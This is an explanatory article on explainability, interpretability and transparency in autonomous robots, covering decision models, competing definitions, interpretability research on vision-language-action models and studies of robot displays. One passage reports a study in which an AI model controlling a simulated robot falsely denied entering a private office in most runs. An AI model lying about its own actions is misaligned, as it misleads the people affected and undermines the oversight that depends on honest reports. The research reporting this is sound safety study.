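# Explanation, Interpretability and Transparency in Autonomous Robots

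## Why people ask robots to explain themselves

An autonomous robot senses its surroundings and chooses its own actions. People who live or work near one sometimes cannot tell what it is doing or why, so they ask. Explainability is a robot's ability to answer them. An explanation is an answer that lets a particular listener understand why something happened or why someone did it. Much of the research comes from human-robot interaction (HRI), the study of how people and robots communicate and work together. Two related terms, interpretability and transparency, concern how far a person can follow or inspect a robot's workings, though researchers disagree about how the terms differ.

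### The drink in the pantry

*Explainable Autonomous Robots* (Sakai and Nagai, 2021) starts with the example of a user who asks a robot for a cold fizzy drink. The fridge is the obvious place to look, but the robot goes to the pantry.

A user who expected the robot to turn towards the fridge might ask "What are you doing now?", and the robot can reply that it is going to get a drink from the pantry. Drinks in the pantry are warm, so the user may then ask how they will get a cold one. The robot will pour the drink into a cup and add ice. The user may still wonder why the robot is going to this trouble if there is a cold can in the fridge. Sakai and Nagai offer two possible answers: the user's younger brother drank it this morning, or this way the user can have a cold drink when heading out later.

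Those last two answers seem to describe different situations. In one, the fridge is empty, while in the other it presumably still has a can in it that the robot is leaving for later. Either answer would satisfy most people, but at any given time at least one of them is probably false.

Philosophers call the thing that needs explaining the explanandum, which here is the robot's trip to the pantry. The explanans is what someone offers to explain it, such as the fact that the brother emptied the fridge. The listener, often called the "explainee" in the literature, is the person who receives the explanation. What needs explaining depends on the listener. The brother already knows what happened to the can, so if he asks, he probably needs to hear something else.

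Sakai and Nagai do not say how the robot settled on the pantry, but simple arithmetic could do it. The following numbers are an illustration and do not come from their survey. Suppose a trip to the fridge takes 20 seconds. A trip to the pantry takes 50, including the pouring over ice, and always succeeds. The robot puts the chance of finding a drink in the fridge at 0.1, perhaps because its camera caught the brother at breakfast. If it tries the fridge first, it spends 20 seconds for certain and then, nine times in ten, another 50 on the pantry:

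$$20 + 0.9 \times 50 = 65 \text{ seconds on average}$$

Going straight to the pantry takes 50 seconds, so the robot goes to the pantry. If the chance of a drink in the fridge is $p$, trying the fridge first takes $20 + (1-p) \times 50$ seconds on average, which is less than 50 only when $p$ is above 0.4. With these travel times, the choice depends only on how likely the robot thinks it is that the fridge has a drink. A user who feels sure the can is there would do the same calculation and try the fridge first.

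The ingredients of the sum make up a decision model: the states the world can be in, the actions available, what each action does and what it costs. Sakai and Nagai call this a decision-making space and write its core as a function,

$$\delta: A \times S \to S \times \mathbb{R}$$

which takes an action from the set $A$ and a state from the set $S$, and returns the state that follows together with a number for the cost. (This version returns one definite next state. The fridge example also needs a probability, since the robot does not know which state it is in until the door opens.) An algorithm then searches the model, under some constraint such as lowest cost, and produces a plan or a policy. A plan is a sequence of actions: go to the pantry, take the bottle, pour, add ice, carry the cup back. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state. "Fridge first" is really a small policy,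 because what the robot does at the open door depends on what it finds there. Sakai and Nagai use the two words interchangeably, on the ground that one can derive the plan from the policy.

### How a robot gets from sensing to acting

The robot in this example has what *Explainable Goal-driven Agents and Robots* (Sado, Loo and colleagues, 2023) calls a deliberative design. It has a world model, which is an internal representation of itself and its surroundings, and a planner that uses the model to work out how to reach a goal. The robot repeats a cycle in which its sensors detect that the hall is clear and the fridge door is shut, it updates the world model, the planner compares routes, and the motors carry out a step. In the most common version, the software stores beliefs, desires and intentions as separate items. In the kitchen, these would be the belief that the fridge is probably empty,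 the desire to deliver a cold drink and the intention to visit the pantry. An explanation can draw on these items directly because they are already stored in a form close to words.

Other robots have no world model. Sado and colleagues call them reactive because they respond to each stimulus as it comes, one action at a time. The modern way to build one is model-free reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns, by trial and error, a policy for choosing actions that bring reward. Such a robot might also go to the pantry, because pantry trips brought reward in training, but someone who searched its network might not find anything corresponding to the 0.1.

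A learned policy limits what a robot can say about itself. According to Sakai and Nagai, inspecting the policy shows which action the robot has learned to take in each state, but the robot can explain that action only by saying that it should maximise total reward. This explanation is of little use to someone waiting for the robot to bring a drink. Sakai and Nagai's view may be slightly too pessimistic, since they also cite work that splits the expected reward by source. A robot with such a breakdown could at least report that it expected to gain more from saving time than it would lose by risking a spill. Sado and colleagues also describe hybrid designs, in which a planner handles goals and simpler routines handle quick reactions.

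Some of the newest hybrid robots use language-based models for both planning and control. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes such a system from Google DeepMind. A reasoning model monitors the room, plans the steps of a task, tracks progress and handles conversation with people. A second model, a vision-language-action model, turns camera images and language into motor commands. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced a successor to the second model in November 2026. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), describes a trial on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in which a humanoid robot picked metal brackets out of loose bins and sorted them into containers with 96% success. The reasoning model followed the workflow, and the action model moved the arms and hands. Google DeepMind did not disclose how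 many attempts the figure covers.

Using one model to talk to people and another to produce the movements complicates explanation. If a bystander asks why the arm swung wide of a chair, the talking model can presumably report which step it requested, but the other model generated the arm's path.

General-purpose language models, the kind behind chatbots, can now control robots. How well they do depends on how they are connected to the robot. In tests by Anthropic, models mostly failed when they had to drive the joints themselves, but completed real navigation and handling tasks when they supervised a pretrained controller. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) reports a later and broader test in simulation, with ten household and light industrial tasks. Each model had five practice episodes per task, kept only the notes and code it had written, and then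 faced ten new scenes. The best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of its 100 episodes, and the runner-up in 43. Every model walked the robot to its goal in every navigation episode, but none got any laundry to stay in the washing machine, and 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher put only five dishes in the rack.

A robot controlled this way could probably walk to the pantry today, but it might well fumble the bottle. People are most likely to ask why when they have just watched a robot fail or do something unexpected. The notes and code help here because they are files a person can open afterwards, but reading them doesn't by itself establish whether a given note influenced a given movement.

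### Explaining an action and explaining a classification

Most research on explainable AI has concerned systems that do not move. A typical example is a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories. Its decisions are usually explained by pointing to the features of the input that drove the result, such as the stripes that made it label a picture "zebra" or the joint pain that led it to diagnose influenza. *Explainable Agents and Robots* (Anjomshoae, Najjar and colleagues, 2019) calls this data-driven explanation, because it describes how the available data led to the decision. When a robot or software agent explains its own behaviour to a lay user, the paper calls this goal-driven explanation.

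Sakai and Nagai argue that data-driven explanations mainly serve experts who are debugging a model. They point out that joint pain convinces people as a reason for diagnosing influenza because people already connect the two. If a program gave a scraped knee as its reason, people would reject the diagnosis, even if the scraped knee had weighed heavily in the calculation. This argument goes a little far, since a patient who hears that reason learns not to trust the diagnosis, which is useful. But the patient wants to know whether to rely on an output, while the user in the kitchen wants to know how the trip to the pantry leads to a cold drink, which a list of influential pixels would not explain.

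People often need to ask a robot what it is doing. This question hardly comes up with a classifier, because whoever submits a picture for labelling already knows the task. Sakai and Nagai suggest that people can usually skip the question among themselves because they share a type of body, background knowledge and a context. Someone who sees a neighbour walk towards a pantry with an empty glass can guess why. A robot may have wheels, or a gripper that cannot open the fridge door, so the only route available to it may look silly to a person.

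People can examine a classifier's output later, but a robot acts while they watch, in a space they are using, so an explanation that arrives early enough lets them stop it or step aside. Sakai and Nagai note that in disaster response, teams of people and robots have limited communication and may have no time to explain anything, so it can be better for the robot to choose a plan its teammates would have predicted anyway. A household robot has time to explain itself, but if it explained every action, it would give its user far more information than anyone could take in.

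Not everyone around a robot has chosen to deal with it. Sado and colleagues list the roles people play alongside robots as supervisor, operator, mechanic, bystander and teammate. The bystander is the difficult case for explanation. A visitor who meets the robot in the hallway gave it no instruction, does not know about the drink, and may only want to know whether it is about to turn left.

According to Anjomshoae and colleagues, people tend to treat robots as if they had beliefs and intentions, and they make up an explanation when a robot gives none. The user in the kitchen might decide that the robot misheard or forgot where the fridge is. This guess may be wrong, but the user will still act on it, perhaps by repeating the order or by no longer asking for drinks. Anjomshoae and colleagues add that in some situations a wrong guess could endanger the user.

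### From MYCIN to household robots

Programs that explain themselves are about half a century old. MYCIN, which researchers at Stanford University built in the 1970s, advised doctors on bacterial infections by applying several hundred if-then rules. A doctor could ask why the program wanted a piece of information, or how it had reached a conclusion, and it would display the rules involved. This worked because the rules that produced the advice were written in something close to English. Neural networks, which learn their behaviour from data, have no such rules to display.

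Interest in explanation returned in the 2010s after a fairly quiet period, and for robots and agents it rose late in the decade. Anjomshoae and colleagues searched for studies of robots and agents that explicitly communicate explanations, and kept 62 of the 303 they first found. One of the 62 dates from 2014, seven from 2016 and 18 from 2018. These numbers are small and leave out robots that merely move in predictable ways, but the upward trend is clear enough. The review mentions as a possible cause the European Union's data protection law, which many people read as creating a right to an explanation. The studies most often gave transparency and trust as their motives. Only three mentioned debugging, which fits the idea that explaining a robot mostly benefits the people around it. A considerable share of the papers were purely conceptual, lacked any evaluation or dealt with fairly simple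 scenarios.

### Requiring an explanation, and judging one

A care home buying a robot may want the contract to require that the machine explain itself, and after an accident an investigator may have to decide whether it did. A clause saying only that "the robot shall explain its actions" would be nearly useless to either of them. In the pantry case, the robot could satisfy it with the story about the brother, the story about saving a can for later, or the bare statement that it is maximising reward. A useful requirement has to specify which behaviour needs explaining and to whom, and it has to give someone the means to compare the answer with what was in the robot's decision model at the time.

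That comparison matters more when robots speak fluently. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested five of Anthropic's Claude models in six everyday scenarios, first as written hypotheticals and then with the model controlling a simulated robot. The models were nearly always honest in the written version. When controlling a robot, one of them, Fable 5.1, denied having entered a private office in 62 of 100 runs, although it knew or suspected that it had. The researchers designed the scenarios to bring out failures, so the 62% figure is weak evidence of how often this would happen in a real building. Still, the office's owner could have asked a reasonable question and received a clear, plausible answer that was false, and the written test would not have predicted this.

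## Telling explainability from interpretability

Interpretability is the degree to which a person can follow how a robot's model produces its behaviour. The model is whatever turns the robot's inputs into actions, from a two-line rule to a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers. Many researchers use "interpretable" and "explainable" interchangeably, but a care home that does so in a contract could get the wrong robot. The supplier could meet a requirement for an interpretable robot with one that has a clear technical manual but can't answer a resident's questions, or a requirement for an explainable robot with one that answers well but whose workings nobody can follow.

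### Three ways of following a model

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, found that researchers kept calling their models interpretable without defining the word. They seemed to mean several things by it, including three kinds of transparency that Lipton named simulatability, decomposability and algorithmic transparency. Lipton wrote mostly about programs that learn from labelled examples, so these notions fit robots a little less well. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still sorts models by them, and limits the depth of its decision trees to keep the trees simulatable.

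The robot that fetches a drink from the pantry could make the same trip using either of two models. In one version, an engineer has written a rule that the robot should try the fridge first if the chance of finding a drink there is above 0.4, and otherwise go to the pantry. The engineer might store this rule as a behaviour tree, a branching diagram of checks and actions that the robot works through from the top. The fridge branch comes first, and the robot moves on to the pantry branch if the check fails or the fridge is empty. In the other version, a neural network with no written rule turns camera images and the words of the request into motor commands.

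A model is simulatable if a person can work through every calculation from its inputs to its output in a reasonable time. For the rule, this means checking that 0.1 is less than 0.4. OpenVLA, an openly available vision-language-action model, has about 7 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Someone doing one multiplication per parameter, at one per second, would need about 220 years. Lipton concedes that "reasonable" is subjective, but human capacity is limited, which limits how much people can disagree about what counts as reasonable.

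Writing the model as rules doesn't guarantee that anyone can simulate it. A behaviour tree for a whole household might be twelve yes-or-no checks deep, which allows 4,096 endings. A person could trace this morning's route in twelve steps but couldn't hold the whole tree in mind. For this reason, Lipton suggests that there may be two kinds of simulatability, one based on the size of the model and the other on the length of a single calculation. The user who asks about the pantry needs only one route, but a safety inspector who wants to rule out every dangerous route needs the whole tree. Lipton concludes that a deep tree or an unwieldy list of rules can be less transparent than a fairly compact neural network.

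Decomposability requires every input, parameter and calculation to have an intuitive meaning. The 0.4 in the rule has one, since it follows from the two travel times. But if the 0.1 comes from an image-recognition network that detected the brother at breakfast, the rule is decomposable only down to that number. Lipton adds that even readable parameters can mislead. For example, vaccination may appear to raise or lower the risk of flu, depending on whether the model also has inputs for old age and weak immunity. In the neural version of the robot, anyone can look at the input images, but the individual parameters have no obvious meaning.

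Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. For some simple models, mathematicians can prove that training will settle on a single solution, even with new data. Nobody trained the pantry rule, so this is mainly relevant if the robot learns the chance of finding a drink by counting how often it finds one. That method would be easy to analyse, because the estimate approaches the true frequency as long as the household's habits stay the same. Deep networks have no such guarantee. This matters if the supplier retrains the robot overnight, because tests done before the retraining prove little about the new network.

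Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019) adapted these notions in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a survey of about 400 publications. For them, algorithmic transparency concerns the user's ability to understand how the model gets from an input to an output, so a contract that uses the term should specify which meaning applies. They also nest the notions, so that every simulatable model is decomposable. Under Lipton's definitions, a model can be simulatable without being decomposable. Anyone can work out the rule "if x7 is above 0.4, turn left" in a second, but the rule isn't decomposable if nobody knows what x7 measures.

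### Where the two properties come apart

Barredo Arrieta and colleagues treat interpretability as passive and explainability as active. Interpretability is how far a model makes sense to an observer, while explainability covers anything the model does to clarify its internal functions. A rule in a manual stays interpretable while the robot is switched off, but an explanation requires an explainer to act.

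The survey treats explainability and interpretability as characteristics of "a model". This fits poorly with robots that use one model to talk and another to move, because the model that explains is separate from the model it explains. The survey is also inconsistent about the contrast between the two terms, since its glossary defines interpretability as an ability to explain, which sounds active. The contrast is still useful, because a robot can have either property without the other.

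Suppose a user is sure there is a cold can in the fridge and asks why the robot is heading for the pantry. The robot shows its rule on a screen. The user understands every word, but the 0.4 in the rule doesn't answer the question. Adding the current value of 0.1 would help a little, because the user would learn that the robot expects an empty fridge. But the user still wouldn't know why it expects that, which is that the brother drank the can. Sakai and Nagai's formal definition of an explanation accounts for this by ruling out simply handing over the robot's policy. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a review of philosophical and psychological research on explanation, similarly argues that extracting and displaying the chain of causes behind a decision is not enough to explain it, because an ordinary user often can't interpret the chain.

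In the opposite case, nobody can follow how a network works, but someone can still give a true and useful answer about what it did. Suppose the neural version of the robot receives the morning's camera images along with the request. An engineer replays the request in simulation 100 times with the images of the brother taking the can, and 100 times with images of an empty kitchen instead. The robot heads for the pantry in 97 of the runs with the brother and in four of the runs without him. (These numbers are invented.) Without anyone reading the network's parameters, the robot can now tell the user that it skipped the fridge because it saw the brother take the can, and that it would otherwise have looked there.

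This answer leaves out how the network connects the brother with the fridge. It could also be wrong, since the substitute images might differ in some other way, such as the lighting. Still, it gives the user what the printed rule did not. People's explanations of themselves are similar. Lipton points out that humans have none of these kinds of transparency and may use different processes to make decisions and to explain them, yet their explanations are often useful.

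Sakai and Nagai's first requirement for an explaining robot is a decision model that people can interpret. This allows for the present case, because the robot may convert its internal policy into an interpretable one or approximate that policy. The engineer's finding about the brother is a very small approximation of this kind.

### What each definition would lose

Other definitions distinguish the two terms differently. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) covers both in the chapter *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* of its AI Risk Management Framework (2023). *Toward an Interaction-Centered Approach to Robot Trustworthiness* (Mazzola, Ali and colleagues, 2025) defines them for robots. The key wording follows.

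| Source | Interpretability | Explainability |
|---|---|---|
| Barredo Arrieta and colleagues | "a passive characteristic of a model" | "an active characteristic of a model" |
| Miller | "the degree to which an observer can understand the cause of a decision" | the same thing |
| Sakai and Nagai | "how well a person can understand why a decision was made" | giving users what they need to make sense of the robot's plan |
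| NIST | "why" the system made a decision, and its meaning to the user | "how" the system made a decision |
| Mazzola and colleagues | "revealing the inner workings of AI models" | "the robot ability to communicate the reasons behind its decisions" |

Miller takes the wording of his definition from the researchers Biran and Cotton and states that he equates explainability with interpretability. The definition has the advantage of taking the observer into account, since an engineer and a visitor will understand the same robot to different degrees. But it doesn't specify how the observer comes to understand the robot. Miller mentions several ways, including an explanation from the machine and decisions that are easier to understand in the first place. If a contract used this definition, a supplier could choose whichever way was cheaper.

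Some definitions of interpretability don't require a person to know the reason for a decision. *Causal Interpretability for Machine Learning* (2020) lists one by Kim and colleagues, who define interpretability as how consistently a person can predict a model's decisions. A user who has lived with the robot for a month might predict the pantry trip every weekday without knowing why it happens.

NIST comes close to reversing the roboticists' usage. Besides the how and why questions in the table, it assigns the question "what happened?" to transparency. Its second pair of definitions ties explainability to the mechanisms underlying a system's operation, and interpretability to what the output means given the system's purpose. By these definitions, a diagram of the neural network would count towards explainability, and telling the user about the brother would count towards interpretability. NIST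 separates mechanism from meaning, which Miller's definition does not, but a buyer who borrowed its vocabulary would lose the ordinary sense of "explain". Its questions also differ from the ones users ask. For example, "How will I get a cold drink?" is about ice and has little to do with how the system reached a decision. NIST is revising the framework, so anyone who cites it in a contract should name the version.

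Mazzola and colleagues write that interpretability "delves deeper" and needs more detail than explainability. This ordering is reasonable for a robot with a large neural network, where giving a reason requires less detail than showing how the network works. But it suggests that a buyer who demands interpretability will also get explainability, and the example of the user in front of the printed rule shows that this is false. Mazzola and colleagues also describe interpretability as the robot's ability to display its internal functioning. Under this definition, a robot with a perfectly readable rule but no screen would not be interpretable, so interpretability is no longer a passive property.

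In *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, Sokol and Flach (2021) define explainability as a process of reasoning about transparent insights into a system in light of what the listeners already know. The process must produce understanding in a particular group of listeners, which transparency alone doesn't achieve. By this definition, nobody can certify a robot as explainable from its design documents. Someone has to test the explanations on the people who will receive them, which is probably worth doing for a robot in a care home.

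### Rudin's case for models people can read

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, advises using a model that people can read from the start for important decisions, rather than relying on explanations of an opaque one. A buyer might still choose to insist only on good explanations, since an interpretable model can leave the user puzzled and an opaque one can come with a good explanation.

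Rudin uses "black box" to mean a function that is too complicated for anyone to comprehend, or one that its owner keeps secret. The "explanation" researchers give for a black box is usually a separate model that copies most of its behaviour. If the copy were perfect, people could use it instead of the black box. Wherever the copy is imperfect, the explanation is false. Suppose an easily readable copy of the neural pantry robot's network predicts that the robot will skip the fridge whenever it has seen the brother in the kitchen, and this is right on 95 mornings out of 100. On the other five, the user gets a wrong explanation and no sign that it is wrong. The user could easily be asking on one of those five mornings, because unusual cases prompt questions and are also where a simplified copy is likely to be least accurate. Even when the copy predicts correctly, it may do so for a different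 reason than the network.

Lipton also worries that after-the-fact explanations can be plausible but misleading, particularly if developers tune them to please their audience. In one of his examples, one network chooses actions and another learns to put them into words by imitating human players' explanations, so the words can sound right without describing how the system chose.

But two years before Rudin's paper, Lipton had also made an objection that applies to it. Some arguments against black boxes would rule out any model that could match or surpass people at complex tasks. A hospital that insisted on transparent models to win doctors' trust might provide worse care. Sokol and Flach, citing Rudin, argue that engineers are wrong to assume transparency and predictive power are inherently incompatible. Whether a robot has to trade one for the other probably depends on the part of the task.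 Engineers can write a short, readable rule for choosing between the fridge and the pantry that may well be as good as a network, but nobody has written a comparably short rule for picking a bottle off a cluttered shelf from camera images.

Another reply is that readable models need explaining too. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues observe that logistic regression, a simple statistical method that meets all three of Lipton's criteria, may still require after-the-fact explanation for non-experts. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) argues for interactive after-the-fact methods that would help people contest a decision, but concedes that most existing methods are at best reliable locally and misleading about the model as a whole. Together, these points support Rudin's criticism of after-the-fact explanations more than her proposal to use interpretable models instead.

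Rudin notes that "explanation" in this literature means an understanding of how a model works, as opposed to how the world works. In the kitchen example, the user mostly wants to know about the world, where the can is gone. A readable model wouldn't supply that by itself, but it would let someone check that the missing can was what sent the robot to the pantry. Her case for interpretable models is therefore strong for choices with serious consequences that engineers can write down, such as whether a care robot should lift a resident without a human present. With the hybrid designs that Sado and colleagues describe, engineers can follow her advice for the planner and still use a network for the arm. Rudin also counts secret models as black boxes, which matters to buyers because even a short, clear rule is no use to a care home if the supplier refuses to show it.

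### Reading the insides of vision-language-action models

Vision-language-action models, which have no written rules, are currently the hardest case for interpretability. Since 2025, researchers have studied their internal workings with methods adapted from research on language models.

Some parts of a vision-language-action model add up many fixed vectors, with weights that depend on the input. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) translated each vector into the words it makes most likely and picked out groups whose words related to a concept such as slowness. They then held a group's weights at a set value while the model ran. In simulation with OpenVLA, setting the "fast" groups this way moved the robot's hand about 28% further on average than setting the "slow" groups.

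They also tried the method on a real industrial arm, a UR5 running π0-FAST. When the arm carried a toy penguin to a basket, the "low" group produced the lowest paths over ten runs. In a task with a toy seal, the arm carried out only the unaltered commands, and the researchers compared the commands the model would have sent under each intervention. The "slow" group produced the slowest movements in that comparison. Results for the "high" and "fast" groups were much like those with no intervention.

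This is decent evidence that something inside the network corresponding to "slow" affects the movement. But Häon and colleagues wanted to control robots, and explaining them to a bystander is some way off. They warn that a group labelled "slow" can mix "slow and careful" with "slow and stuck", which a person watching a hesitant arm would most want to tell apart.

Finding information inside a network also doesn't establish that the network acts on it. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) used probes, small programs that try to read a fact from a network's internal activity. The probes could decode grounding, the link between words and things in the scene, more than 99% of the time, so the researchers placed the fault later, in the pathway that produces actions. If a supplier built a robot's spoken answers on such a probe, the robot might report that it had identified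 the right can while its arm reached for something else. *Natural State-Prediction Accuracy can Hide Weak Controlled Responsiveness in VLA Readouts* (2026) similarly cautions that a readout can be accurate in ordinary runs and still respond weakly when researchers deliberately change the situation.

One way to test for use is to copy internal activity from one run into another and see whether the behaviour changes. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) applies this to two recent robot models, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, to trace how they process the wording of a request. On the pantry robot, a similar procedure could show whether the word "cold" affected the route, which a user might want to know.

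In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) come closer to an explanation in words. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the robot model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. They gave a feature a name, such as "gripper closing next", only if it was correct at least 90% of the time in runs they had set aside. In their running example, a gripper closes short of a bowl, and someone watching can't tell whether the robot misjudged the bowl's position or closed too early. If the feature for closing turns on while the feature for being near the bowl stays off, the method reports that the decision to close came too early.

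Ahmed and colleagues tested named movement features in two simulated models. In OpenVLA, turning on a feature moved the arm in the named direction for 12 of 14 features, and the share of steps in that direction rose from at most 0.25 to at least 0.92. In π0.5, turning on the feature for movement along one axis cut the share of steps in the named direction from 0.36 to 0.06. The feature affected the arm's movement, but someone who trusted its name would have predicted the opposite effect. Ahmed and colleagues attribute this to how π0.5 encodes its decisions, not to a naming error. They have not yet tried turning on features in a physical robot.

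A language model then turned the record of active features into a short note about each failure. The notes identified the right kind of failure in 15 of 48 cases with OpenVLA, about as often as a mechanical rule working from the same record. On a real Franka arm, which had to put a pot on a stove and a lid on the pot, they were right in 3 of 8 cases. Between 85 and 89% of the language model's answers about OpenVLA's grasping, holding, placing and motion matched the record, which suggests that many wrong diagnoses came from gaps in the list of features. As an alarm, the method did about as well in simulation as one that used the network's full internal activity. On the real arm, the main alarms were not clearly better than chance, though the best variant caught 8 of 11 stove failures with one false alarm, typically two seconds before the operator stopped the arm. Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026),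 in *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, likewise used features of OpenVLA to predict failures before the robot reached an unrecoverable state, and had a vision-language model describe the recurring patterns.

An engineer could probably use notes like these, even at their present accuracy, as a hint about where to look, but they would do little for the user in the kitchen. The names that Ahmed and colleagues chose cover grippers, contact with objects and stages of a task, and can't be combined into an explanation like "your brother drank it". They also scored the diagnoses against recorded labels, not by what a listener learned from them. So far, this research has made some vision-language-action models more interpretable, mostly in simulation, but has barely begun to make robots more explainable to the people around them.

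### A test for a written requirement

A reader can find out which property a clause demands by testing it on two imaginary robots. The silent robot runs on the short pantry rule, which its manual prints in full, and it never answers anyone. The answering robot runs on a network that nobody can follow, but it gives everyone who asks a true, usable answer. The clause demands interpretability if only the silent robot satisfies it, explainability if only the answering robot does, both properties if neither robot does, and neither property if both robots do.

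| Wording of the clause | Silent robot | Answering robot | What it demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| The supplier shall document the decision rules so that a technician can work through them. | passes | fails | interpretability |
| The robot shall tell anyone who asks why it acted as it did. | fails | passes | explainability |
| The robot shall answer users' questions, and a technician shall be able to trace each answer through its decision rules. | fails | fails | both |
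| People shall be able to understand the robot. | arguably passes | arguably passes | neither |

The test also works on official wording. *What goes into an explanation?*, a page in the UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) guidance on AI decisions in general, describes a "rationale explanation" as the reasons behind a decision, delivered in an accessible and non-technical way. The silent robot fails because it delivers nothing, and the answering robot passes, so this wording describes explainability. NIST's definition of explainability as a representation of a system's mechanisms gives the opposite result, because the silent robot's manual is such a representation and the answering robot has none. A care home that asked for "explainability" and cited NIST could therefore have to accept the silent robot and reject the one that answers its residents.

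## Telling explanation from transparency

Transparency is how much people can see of a robot's state, goals and workings. A robot that shows a blue light whenever it heads for the pantry is more transparent than one that gives no signal, but the user can't tell from the light why the robot didn't go to the fridge. Lipton used the word to mean how well people can follow a model. HRI researchers usually use it much more broadly, to cover lights, screens, speech and the path of an arm, and some include explanations too. A care home whose contract requires a "transparent" robot could therefore receive almost anything from one with a coloured light to one that gives a full account of its reasons.

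### How researchers use the words

Wallkötter, Tulli and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Embodied Agents Through Social Cues*, reviewed research on robots and virtual characters that use their own behaviour to make themselves understood. A keyword search covering 2009 to 2019 found 263 papers. Two of the researchers judged each one separately, discussed their disagreements and kept 32. They then sorted the papers by the term in the title. Twelve titles used transparency and nine used explainability, including two that used both. Nine others used expressivity, understandability, predictability or communicability, and five used none of these terms. These counts add up to 33, one more than the number of papers kept, so there is an error somewhere. The search only returned papers that mentioned transparency, interpretability or explainability in the title, abstract or keywords, so it probably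 undercounts researchers who prefer another word.

The definitions had more in common than the titles. Each described a capability or component of the robot, concerned its internal workings, such as its intentions or plans, and had a person as the recipient. Wallkötter and colleagues define explainability as the ability to provide information about these workings through social cues, such as gaze or speech, so that an observer "can infer how/why the embodied agent behaves the way it does". This wording does not separate how a robot acts from why. A robot that turned its camera towards the pantry before setting off would help an observer work out how it was getting the drink. That might be enough to make it explainable under the definition, although the observer could not learn from the movement that the robot was going there because the brother had emptied the fridge.

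*Joint Action Language Modelling for Transparent Policy Execution* (Wulff, Maharjan and colleagues, 2025) describes transparency as mostly covering what a robot does and how, which helps people work out why, while explainability also states the reason. *A Multi-Modal Explainability Approach for Human-Aware Robots in Multi-Party Conversation* (Bečková, Pócoš and colleagues, 2025) similarly distinguishes making the underlying processes visible from giving the reasons for a behaviour. In the kitchen, a robot that says "I'm getting a bottle from the pantry and will pour it over ice" would be transparent, and adding "your brother drank the can" would explain why it is getting a bottle.

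Wulff and colleagues also built a model that is transparent in their sense. It controls an arm that pushes objects around a board, and outputs a short description of its next step along with the movement. The movements matched an expert's poorly in either order, with a similarity of 0.04 when the model generated the movement first and 0.01 when it generated the description first, where 1 would be a perfect match. The order matters more to a listener than that small difference, because a description generated after the movement can't have guided it and instead reports a choice the model has already made.

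Other researchers treat explainability as a part of transparency. The draft standard described in *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) defines transparency as honest information, relevant to the causes of a decision, in a form meaningful to the person who receives it. It treats explainability as the part of transparency that non-experts can access. Winfield and colleagues report that the European Commission's expert group on AI similarly divides transparency into traceability, explainability and communication.

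If the pantry robot announced its trip without giving a reason, it would be transparent by Wulff and colleagues' definition but would probably fail the draft standard, which requires causes. The division into what, how and why is easier to apply to a robot's answer, because anyone can check whether the answer contains a reason. But the draft standard has the advantage of including the word "honest". The Claude-controlled robot that denied entering a private office gave its listener information about its own behaviour, and the other definitions don't clearly exclude that information.

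### State, reasoning and expected outcome

The US Army Research Laboratory developed a model of transparency for people who supervise autonomous machines. Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, built it on the idea of situation awareness, which is a person's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. The model has three levels, and the pantry robot could provide all of them:

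| Level | What the machine shows | In the kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | its current actions and plans | "Going to the pantry for a bottle." |
| 2 | its reasoning | "The fridge has a 10% chance of a drink, so trying it first would take 65 seconds on average. The pantry takes 50." |
| 3 | the outcome it expects | "You'll have a cold drink in 50 seconds." |

Level 2 answers a why-question, so this model also places explanation inside transparency. Level 3 adds a forecast, which what-, how- and why-questions don't quite cover. A user who hears only that the fridge is probably empty might still worry about getting a warm drink, and can learn from the forecast whether to expect one.

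*Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency For Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* reports simulation experiments from two projects, in which operators consistently performed better as the machine became more transparent. DST Group, the Australian defence research organisation, counted five studies that varied the level of transparency and measured outcomes such as performance, workload and trust. These results are encouraging for supervisors whose job is to watch the machine on a screen, but they are weaker evidence about care home residents, who have other things to do and no training in reading the display.

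### Displays of a robot's decisions

*Improving Robot Transparency* (Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson, 2017) provides better evidence about untrained people. Its robot, R5, is a small tracked vehicle that searches a space for people. R5 has six built-in goals, or "drives", each with a priority and a condition that triggers it. For example, it roams by default, backs away when an obstacle is close, and performs a routine of movements and coloured lights when it detects heat that could come from a person. A screen showed a diagram of the drives with the active ones highlighted, and nobody explained the diagram to the viewers.

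In the first experiment, 45 people watched a five-minute video online, 22 without the diagram and 23 with it. The researchers had matched the groups on characteristics such as gender and programming experience. Viewers wrote down what the robot's task was, why it stopped, why its lights flashed and what the person in the video was doing. One researcher, who didn't know which group each answer came from, scored three of each viewer's answers out of two (the fourth question had turned out to be ambiguous). The average total was 1.86 out of 6 without the diagram and 3.39 with it, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.0065).

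In the second experiment, 55 adult visitors to a science centre in Bristol watched the robot itself, with the screen on during some periods and off during others. The visitors who saw the screen on again understood the robot significantly better (p = 0.0013). They were also eight years younger on average, and more of them had technical degrees, so this result alone would be less convincing. Together, the two experiments make a fairly strong case that a simple display helps people understand the robot.

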